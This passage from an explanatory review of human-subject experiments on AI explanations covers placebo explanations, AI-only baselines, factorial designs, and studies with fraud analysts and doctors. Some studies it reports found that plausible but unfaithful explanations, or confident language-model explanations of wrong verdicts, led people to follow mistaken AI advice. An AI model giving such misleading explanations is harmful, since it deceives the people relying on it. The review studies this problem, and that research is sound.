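| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Explanations written by ChatGPT-5 were associated with both more use of right advice and more correction of wrong advice. That is much better evidence of appropriate reliance than a rise in agreement alone. It is also a more favourable result for written explanations than Bansal and colleagues had found on similar questions. The expert explanations used here came from their study.

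The 24-point gain in accuracy is large, but the gain in corrections depends on only four AI mistakes, and a different four might have been harder to spot. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and corrections, which suggests a reporting error. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### What a claim about trust needs

To claim that an explanation improves trust, researchers need at least an AI-only condition, cases in which the AI is wrong, and a measure of behaviour as well as a questionnaire. Without the AI-only condition, they can't tell how much people would have trusted the same predictions anyway. If the AI is never wrong, any increase in trust will look like an improvement. If they rely on the questionnaire alone, they may choose the explanation that people trust more but use less well, as in the meal experiment.

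The AI also has to be wrong often enough for researchers to measure how people respond to its mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, a participant who judges 20 cases will see one mistake on average. Researchers can include extra mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues did, but then overall accuracy in the study no longer represents everyday use. They should report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice, so that readers can work out the result for an AI with a different error rate. That calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable AI the same way, but they may not once they notice how rarely it is wrong.

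## Placebo explanations

An explanation could alter people's decisions even if its content were nonsense. It gives them more to read, so they may spend longer on each case. Coloured words draw their attention to passages they might have skipped, and a system that gives reasons may seem more competent than one that only gives answers. Comparing real explanations with an AI-only condition can't separate these effects from the effect of the content, so some researchers add a group that gets placebo explanations.

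### From a photocopier to a recommender

The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let them go first, and gave either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but didn't help when it was larger. The psychologists proposed that people think about the content of a reason only when something prompts them to, such as a large request.

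*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software could produce the same effect. Thirty people in a laboratory used a prototype that gave nutrition advice with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. Both kinds of explanation raised trust by a similar amount. But each group had only about ten people, so the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups extends roughly 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Real explanations could therefore have raised trust much more than placebos did, or much less.

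People may also respond differently to placebo explanations from a machine than to those from a person. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebo explanations increased trust when participants thought a person had given them, but not when they thought a machine had.

### Ways to build a placebo

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the real explanation is a bar chart showing low income and a short credit history as the main reasons. Researchers could replace the chart with any of four placebos.

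| Placebo | Loan example | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | "The application did not meet the model's criteria" | Presence of an explanation | It sounds vaguer than a real explanation |
| Random highlights or weights | A chart with bars of random length | Format, colours, number of features | It gives false information and may look absurd |
| Irrelevant features | A note on which weekday the application arrived | Amount of specific detail | It may make the model look foolish |
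| Real explanation of another case | The chart for another rejected applicant | Format, style and typical content | It may clash with the details of this case |

A placebo that gives an empty reason can still be true, so it is the least likely kind to mislead. In the 2025 Social Security experiment, one placebo read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", but participants had just seen that 70 was the right age. The real explanation added that this person would live long and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Researchers also need to match the length of the two texts. In that experiment, some placebos were longer than the real explanations, so participants who received them had more to read and learned less from it.

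Random highlights look more like the real display, but they mark words or features as important when they weren't. For this reason, Shymanski and colleagues consider random and false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. Other researchers use them as placebos anyway, for example when testing random and irrelevant explanations with fraud analysts.

An explanation borrowed from another case is the most realistic placebo. Researchers should borrow it from a case with the same AI output, since otherwise it may support the opposite answer. Even then, it still carries some information. If income matters in most of the model's predictions, users can correctly learn this from another applicant's chart. Comparing the borrowed chart with the real one therefore measures only the value of case-specific details, whereas using random weights removes the general information too. Researchers can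 also use placebos without human participants, as *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did with language models as judges.

### Random highlights in hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018) ran the fake hotel review experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. People alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI 87%. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. People who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation were right 61.9% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap of the ten words the model weighted most were right 72.5% of the time. Another group saw the prediction with ten words highlighted at random.

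Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data, using the framework that compares people with an ideal reasoner.

| Added to the AI's prediction | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real heatmap | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

These gains are relative to the AI-only condition, which matches the original figures: the real heatmap's gain is 10.6 points over the prediction alone and would be 21 over unaided people. So random highlights produced about two thirds of the improvement that a study without a placebo would have credited to the explanation.

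We can't tell from the overlapping intervals whether real heatmaps were better than random ones, because both gains are measured against the same group. A rough calculation that treats the 1,600 judgements in each condition as independent gives an interval of about 0 to 6 points for the difference between the two heatmaps. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since each person made 20 of those judgements.

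Lai and Tan also found that people agreed with the AI 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones (p < 0.001). They conclude that people drew useful information from the real heatmaps, but these may simply have looked more convincing. If real heatmaps had made people follow the AI 5.3 points more often, whether it was right or wrong, then with an AI that is right 87% of the time, accuracy would have risen by about 3.9 points (0.87 × 5.3 − 0.13 × 5.3), more than the 3-point difference in the reanalysis. People followed the AI's right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones when they saw random heatmaps (p = 0.015), but not when they saw real ones, so there is little sign that real heatmaps helped them spot mistakes.

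Extra text also influenced people in another part of the experiment. Lai and Tan told some participants that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing when there are two answers. These participants followed the AI more often than those given no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant the AI was correct 5 times out of 10.

### A placebo that beat chance

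A placebo explanation can also reveal clues elsewhere on the screen. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. Participants judged ten pairs of models from bar charts of the most important features.

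Some charts showed SHAP values, others showed the weights of two simple models (ridge and lasso regression), and the placebo charts showed random weights. Each participant saw one kind of chart and one version of the data, either a dense version with 19 features or a sparse version with 27.

| Chart | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
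| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random weights can't help anyone choose, so the placebo groups should have scored about 50%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants used the prediction error displayed for each model, although the instructions had warned them not to rely on it alone. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have given the right answer in five of the ten dense pairs and six of the ten sparse ones, which is almost exactly how the placebo groups scored. The researchers say a further experiment would have to confirm that participants used the error this way.

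On the sparse data, SHAP seems to add 19.5 points compared with a coin toss, but only 9.3 compared with the placebo. The ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than the placebo, perhaps because people studied the chart and ignored the more useful number beside it. Dinu and colleagues had no group without charts, so they couldn't check whether people would have done as well or better with the error figures alone.

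### Satisfied users who learned less

Two 2025 studies tested placebos as teaching aids. In both, participants practised with one kind of explanation or none, then took a test without help. In the first, the Social Security experiment, the average test error was 2.52 years after practice with real explanations, 2.87 after practice with none and 3.05 after practice with placebos, though real explanations and placebos satisfied people about equally. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, put the average errors of the placebo and no-explanation groups within half a year of each other.

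The second study, from *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used chess puzzles. When participants made a wrong move in practice, the AI recommended a better one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also read a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also read a real one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants scored higher on puzzles if they were fast and made few mistakes.

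| Average puzzle score | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Real explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The placebo group did best during practice and worst on the test. It scored significantly lower than the group with real explanations, but the groups with real explanations and no explanations didn't differ significantly in their test scores. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly among the three groups.

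The chess scores are weaker evidence than the Social Security results. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. This left only 70 people and may have undone some of the balance from random assignment. The screen also blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, so the group without explanations had fewer interruptions.

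Placebos didn't significantly raise satisfaction above the level without explanations in either study. Neither study therefore supports the argument by Shymanski and colleagues that nearly any explanation satisfies users more than none, which would make a group without explanations too weak a baseline. In the Social Security experiment, people with larger test errors were less satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39).

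### Explanations that are partly correct

Real explanations are often only partly correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with four degrees of correctness on 200 people. Participants saw a wavy line and guessed whether a simulated AI would label it A or B. The label depended on whether a certain stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, but the line had many similar bumps elsewhere. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that supposedly determined the label.

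One group saw a heatmap that covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch, and kept its colours and general appearance the same. Participants made 20 practice guesses with feedback, then 20 test guesses without feedback.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Correct guesses in the test | People who agreed that they understood the AI |
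|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. It fell only slightly further between 70% and 55% correctness, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of ten points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. An explanation method that is slightly more faithful to the model may therefore make no noticeable difference to users, but this experiment can't show how much inaccuracy they can tolerate.

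With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of the test right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%, but more than a third of participants in those two groups still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

This design isolates the effect of an explanation's content better than comparing a real explanation with an empty sentence does, because the displays differ only in where the highlight falls. But every group had a heatmap, so the researchers can't tell whether the poor ones were useless or drew people away from the right part of the line. Given the task, people without a heatmap would probably have scored close to 50%, but nobody tested this. It was also a proxy task, and whether people follow real advice might depend less on whether the explanation is correct.

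### Expecting help from an AI

People can also respond to the belief that an AI is helping them, regardless of what the AI does. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this with word puzzles and an AI that didn't exist. In their second experiment, 75 people whose data passed the checks solved 40 puzzles without the supposed AI and 40 while believing that it was reading their stress levels through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty.

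Participants expected to solve about 24 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without. They solved about 61% in both halves but rated their performance higher in the half with the imaginary AI. People who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to do relatively better in that half (a correlation of 0.28). This could mean that confidence helps, but the researchers didn't assign confidence at random, so something else may explain the link.

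The evidence that such beliefs change behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they change ratings. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tetris players who knew that the game adapted to them played differently from players who didn't. In their own first experiment, with 255 usable participants, descriptions of two imaginary AIs made no significant difference to the number of puzzles solved. One description raised people's expectations and their later ratings of their own performance, but the other, the webcam description, had no significant effect on either.

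The webcam description had a clear effect only in the second experiment, where each person worked both with and without the supposed AI. The puzzles and procedure had also changed, so the direct comparison may not explain the difference between the experiments. Still, it would be sensible to show each participant only one version of a system and to introduce it in the same words to every group. If only the group with explanations hears about an "advanced explainable AI", its members may rate the system higher because of the introduction.

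### When a placebo misfires

Participants who notice that a placebo's highlighted words are random may ignore the highlights or lose faith in the AI. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared real and random explanations for classifiers of different accuracy. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, mistrust was most common among people who saw random explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation.

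A placebo explanation that lowers people's accuracy makes the real explanation look more helpful than it is. Suppose people get 78% of cases right with the AI's output alone, 81% with a real explanation added, and 74% with an absurd placebo added instead. Accuracy with the real explanation is 7 points higher than with the placebo, but only 3 points higher than with the AI's output alone. Researchers can detect this problem by including both comparison groups. They can also ask participants at the end of the study whether the explanations seemed to fit the cases, since asking earlier might make them suspicious.

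Placebos also usually involve some deception. Kosch and colleagues told participants the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data. That is reasonable for word puzzles, but telling a doctor afterwards is too late if a false explanation has already affected a patient. Researchers can reduce the risk by using old cases with known outcomes, or by warning everyone in advance that some explanations may be uninformative. This warning may also make people more sceptical of real explanations, so every group should get it. Reasons that are true but uninformative require less deception than random highlights or an explanation taken from another case.

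### Choosing the comparison

An AI-only condition is enough for a company that wants to know whether adding an explanation to its tool improves decisions, because the company would add the text, colours and content together and needs only their combined effect. If the study finds no benefit and the confidence interval rules out a useful one, a placebo group would add little of practical value. A placebo group could still interest a researcher who suspects that good content helped people while the cluttered display hindered them.

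Researchers need a placebo when they claim that an explanation helps because it is true, or because people understand the model's reasoning. They also need one to show that a rise in trust or satisfaction depends on the explanation's content. The study should still include the AI-only group, because a real explanation can beat a placebo without being better than no explanation.

The reason for a gain can also matter to the company. If highlights help only by making people follow the AI more often, they will help less with a less accurate AI.

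## Comparisons with other systems and simpler aids

People who could use an AI with explanations can often use something else instead, such as a search engine or a simple scorecard. An ablation measures what the explanations add to a system, but researchers must compare the system with these alternatives to learn whether people should choose it.

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In an invented example, a bank's loan officers get 80% of decisions right with their current scorecard, and the bank tries two AI tools.

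| | Without explanations | With explanations | Incremental effect | Gain over the scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 74% | 78% | +4 points | −2 points |
| Tool B | 85% | 85% | 0 points | +5 points |

Tool A's explanations work, but the bank should keep its scorecard. Tool B is worth buying, but its explanations don't contribute to its success.

### Language-model explanations or search results

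*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations with search results, which many people already use. Eighty online participants each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. One group had no help. A second read ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and a third read a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same passages. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side.

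| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall accuracy was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with no help. People who read explanations therefore seem to have been about as accurate as people who read passages, and they took less than half as long. But each group had only 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is about 8 points either side. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who had no help.

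Which aid is better on average depends on how often the model is right. Explanations did 8 points better than passages when ChatGPT was right and 19 points worse when it was wrong, so the two would do equally well with a model that is right about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. With a model that is right 95% of the time, explanations would do almost 7 points better if people responded to them in the same way, but people would still miss most of the model's remaining mistakes.

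The experiment can't show what the explanations added to the verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the people who read the explanations. The comparison between passages alone and passages with an explanation is the closest thing to an ablation, but the explanation also gave the verdict.

Showing arguments for both answers reduced overreliance, but it also lowered accuracy when the ordinary explanation would have been right. By a rough calculation, overall accuracy with these arguments was 69%, no better than with the passages.

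### Highlighting similar text

A simple aid can also beat a model explanation by helping people with their own task. Conference organisers use models to score how well each potential reviewer's past work matches a submitted paper, then use the scores to help choose reviewers. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study at Carnegie Mellon University, used a stand-in for this job in which 271 people picked which of three news articles a summary described. Everyone saw a model's similarity score for each article, and four of the five randomly assigned groups also saw highlights in the articles. Chen and Talwalkar describe the same experiment.

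On the hard questions, all three articles covered the same topic, and the article with the highest score was the right one only a third of the time. People who saw just the scores got 46.6% of these questions right. Accuracy fell to 35.2% with SHAP highlights and to 36.7% when an automatic summarizer highlighted key sentences. It rose to 58.6% when a program highlighted the sentences in each article closest in meaning to those in the summary. People in that group also took less time, 33 seconds per question compared with 42 for people who saw only the scores, so extra time can't explain their higher accuracy.

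Explaining the score helps little when the score itself is a poor guide, whereas marking similar sentences shows people where to check the details they need. Chen and Talwalkar note that this marking isn't a model explanation, and they recommend that researchers who test explanations include such alternatives.

However, the comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers designed the similarity highlights for this task, and they had edited some summaries to include a detail that appeared only in the right article. They left SHAP at its default output, and people in the SHAP group were the most likely to complain about too many highlights. The experiment is good evidence against using default SHAP highlights for this task, but a version with fewer highlights might have done less harm.

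### When whole systems differ

The confound is larger when researchers compare two complete systems. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people type questions about a prediction model. A language model translates each question into commands, such as "find the most important features for this patient". The system runs the commands and puts the results into a written reply.

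The researchers compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard that offers similar analyses through menus and charts. Forty-five health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with each system.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: accuracy on those | 66.1% | 91.8% |
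| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: accuracy on those | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

These are large differences, and 73% of the health workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. But the study can't show that explanations help, because both systems provided them. Participants answered questions about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to one prediction, rather than making decisions about patients. Such questions suit a system that lets users type them in.

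TalkToModel also had a different interface from the dashboard, gave answers faster, showed less information at a time and chose the explanation method for the user. Slack and colleagues traced almost half of the mistakes made with the dashboard to two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer these, people had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. A better menu might therefore have closed much of the gap without any conversation.

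He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, later tested how conversation affects decisions. 306 people judged loan applications, and the dashboard and chat interface used the same set of explanation methods. Conversation improved understanding and trust to a limited extent, but people overrelied on the AI with both interfaces, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. So an interface can make it much easier to find facts about a model without making people better at deciding when to follow it.

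### Separating the parts with a factorial design

Researchers can separate the effects of several components by testing every combination of them, which is called a factorial design. For TalkToModel, they could build the chat interface and the dashboard each with and without explanations. They could then measure what explanations add by comparing the versions with and without them, and measure the effect of the interface by comparing chat with dashboard.

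Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used this design to study explanations and source links in chatbot answers. In August 2024, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes/no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers generated Theta's answers in advance and varied whether each one was right, whether it included a paragraph of explanation and whether it included three links. Every participant saw all eight combinations, one per question.

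| Accuracy | No links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| **Theta right** | | |
| No explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| **Theta wrong** | | |
| No explanation | 21.8% | 31.8% |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 23.1% |

When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation reduced accuracy by 4.6 points without links (from 21.8% to 17.2%) and by 8.7 points with them (from 31.8% to 23.1%). The average of these two changes, called the main effect of explanations, was a loss of about 7 points. Adding links raised accuracy by 10.0 points without an explanation and by 5.9 points with one, a main effect of about 8 points.

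When Theta was wrong, users' accuracy was 21.8% with the bare answer and 23.1% with both explanations and links, because the harm from explanations and the benefit from links nearly cancelled out. A study that compared only these two conditions would have missed both effects. When Theta was right, explanations raised accuracy by about 9 points and links by about 4.

The design can also show interactions, where the effect of one component depends on whether the other is present. Explanations and links each made people more confident, for example, but together they raised confidence by less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found no significant interaction for accuracy, so the difference between losses of 4.6 and 8.7 points may be due to chance.

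The sizes of these effects depend on the materials. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is why accuracy was so low when Theta was also wrong. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links from chatbots. When participants had links, they opened at least one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing that sources existed, or from growing suspicious of answers that had none.

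Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and there were only three such questions, so those questions may have been easier. But Si and colleagues similarly found that, among people who had only the explanation, the most common reason for correctly rejecting a wrong one was that it contradicted itself.

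### Explanations for people who can read the evidence

In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 208 people to three groups. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdict, one saw explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty figure. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used, which gave all three groups a good alternative to explanations. Each person judged eight claims, chosen so that right and wrong verdicts each came with both high and low certainty.

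Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers originally planned to ask participants whether each claim was true, but people in a pilot study mostly read the documents and ignored the AI.

| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Certainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
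| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Helpfulness rating (out of 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement, but reliance didn't differ significantly among the groups. Participants without explanations compensated by reading more of the evidence. An ablation measures what an explanation adds to everything else people can use, so the same explanation might have had a larger effect if participants couldn't open the documents.

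*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the experiment, contrasts this result with the overreliance that Si and colleagues and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found. It suggests that explanations are less likely to mislead people who can check the quoted evidence on the same screen. This is plausible, but the experiment could not confirm it because every group had documents. The results also do not rule out some harm, since the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +13 points for the effect of verdict explanations on overreliance.

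The experiment varied the AI's certainty independently of its correctness, so the effects of each could be measured separately. People used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% of the time when it was low. Unlike a well-calibrated AI, however, this one was no more likely to be right when its certainty was high. The experiment therefore can't show how much a well-calibrated certainty figure would help, with or without an explanation.

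### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison gives both systems equal information. If only one of them shows the AI's prediction, as in Si and colleagues' comparison of explanations with passages, a difference in accuracy may come from the prediction. Researchers can show the prediction in both systems, or test all four combinations of prediction and passages.

Participants also need equal training on the systems being compared. Slack and colleagues gave a tutorial for each system and randomized the order in which people used them, which is a sound approach for newcomers. The results are weaker evidence about staff who have used a dashboard for years and could find the right chart in seconds.

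Equal tuning means putting similar effort into both designs. In the matching experiment, researchers could have limited SHAP to its few strongest words per article and used practice questions to settle the details of both kinds of highlighting before the main test. The SHAP group might still have done worse, but default settings could not have been the reason.

Explanations should be compared with an alternative that people would really use. A placebo explanation doesn't qualify, since nobody would choose to use one. A confidence score is a good candidate because it is easy to produce and quick to read, and explanations did not significantly improve on it in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, likewise reports that individual explanations did not significantly improve performance compared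 with showing the AI's confidence.

Explanations can also be compared with extra time on the task. If reading an explanation takes 30 seconds, researchers can give another group 30 more seconds with the case. When the explanation saves time, they need to consider what people could do with the time saved. At the speeds in Si and colleagues' experiment, someone working for an hour would judge about 59 claims with explanations and get 15 wrong, or judge 24 with passages and get 6 wrong. A newsroom with hundreds of minor claims to sort might prefer the explanations. One that has to check a few serious accusations could use the passages, or use the explanations and spend the time saved on a second check of each claim.

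## Professionals at their own tasks and tests in live systems

Most of the experiments so far used online participants, who had little experience of the task and stood to lose at most a small bonus if they got it wrong. A fraud analyst or a radiologist knows what ordinary cases look like and which mistakes are serious, and can often pass a difficult case to a colleague. Researchers have therefore also tested explanations with professionals doing their own kind of work, and occasionally in businesses that were already using the system.

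### Doctors with and without a whole system

Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, led an early test with doctors. In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), he and his colleagues asked five anaesthesiologists to judge from past surgical data whether patients were at risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. Their system, Prescience, predicts this risk from standard operating-room sensors and shows which factors contribute to it, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*.

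The doctors did better with Prescience than without it, but Prescience always showed them the risk figure and the explanation together. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that the experiment therefore provides no evidence of what the explanations added.

A lung-cancer study in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* has the same gap. Twenty physicians each predicted the course of ten real cases, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would stay under control rose from 57% to 65%. The model's predictions, the explanations or the second look at each case could have caused the gain.

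### Three fraud analysts and a balanced sample

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included an AI-only condition. The study took place with an online retailer whose model gives every order a fraud score. The retailer's software automatically approves low-scoring orders and declines high-scoring ones, and human analysts review the rest. Three professional analysts reviewed past orders in three stages, first with only the order details, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation as well.

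The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which divides a tree-based model's score among its features. Each explanation listed the six most important features, with red for those that pointed towards fraud and green for those that pointed away from it.

Analysts were right about 62.0% of orders with the details alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations, depending on which of three types they saw. The explanations therefore seem to have restored much of the accuracy lost with the score, but analysts still did slightly better with no AI help. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran the study, report that it was not. For SHAP, the explanation type with the highest accuracy, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain over the score alone runs from 0 to 18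 percentage points.

The three methods often explained the same score differently. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their listed features. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations. Yet accuracy did not differ significantly among the methods.

Half the orders in the experiment were fraudulent, a far higher share than analysts see at work. The analysts could only approve or decline an order, whereas at work they can also escalate it to a senior colleague. Every mistake also counts equally towards accuracy, though approving a fraudulent $2,000 order costs the retailer more than blocking a genuine $20 one.

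### The same analysts under realistic conditions

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. This time, about 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the actual rate among orders that analysts review. Analysts could escalate, and each condition had 500 orders. The researchers also added two placebo conditions, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

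| Condition | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Orders escalated | Average time | Dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only (unaided) | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Score (AI-only) | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
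| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

Adding LIME to the score did not significantly change accuracy or speed. Accuracy was 82.2% with the score alone and 83.2% with LIME, while the average time per order rose from 51.3 to 57.7 seconds. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the work significantly, by 16 and 14 seconds per order. Unaided work had an accuracy of 76.6% and took 79.2 seconds per order, so a comparison only with unaided work, like the one in the Prescience experiment, would have made LIME look like a clear success.

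The times include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated order, to represent the senior analyst's work. Without the penalty, a rough calculation gives 44 seconds for unaided analysts, 38 with the score, and between 42 and 49 with real explanations. The score therefore saved time mostly by reducing escalations, which an experiment without the option to escalate could not have shown. The explanations slowed analysts mostly by making them spend longer on the order itself.

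### Measuring mistakes in money

Dollar regret is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through the analysts' mistakes. With the values Amarasinghe and colleagues chose,

dollar regret = (0.8 × value of genuine orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders).

A genuine order is worth four times its price, counting the sale itself and likely later purchases worth three times as much. If an analyst blocks it, the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the price. An approved fraud costs three times the price, because the retailer loses the goods, refunds the cardholder, pays charges and may attract more fraud. Escalated orders count as correct decisions but incur the time penalty.

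Suppose 100 orders cost $100 each, 15 are fraudulent, and the possible revenue is $34,000. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time and loses $4,500, a dollar regret of 13.2%. An analyst who catches ten of the frauds but blocks 15 genuine orders is right 80% of the time but loses $2,700, a dollar regret of 7.9%.

Approving every order would have been more accurate than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions. Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy, because they blocked fewer genuine orders, but also the highest dollar regret, because they caught fewer frauds. This difference was not significant either. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the data are compatible with LIME leading analysts to miss many more frauds or to catch slightly more.

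The researchers chose the weights after the experiment, with advice from the analysts. Choosing them that late would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the researchers also tried a wide range of other weights, and no combination produced a significant difference in dollar regret between conditions.

### Confident analysts and ignored nonsense

Analysts also rated their confidence after each decision. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the order details alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with real explanations. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had relied on these ratings, they would have concluded that the explanations helped.

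When explanations listed random or irrelevant features, analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had no AI help. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but they did not make measurably better decisions with the sensible ones. A placebo that analysts recognize so easily is a weak test of whether an explanation's content matters, though in this case the real explanations had no measurable benefit to account for.

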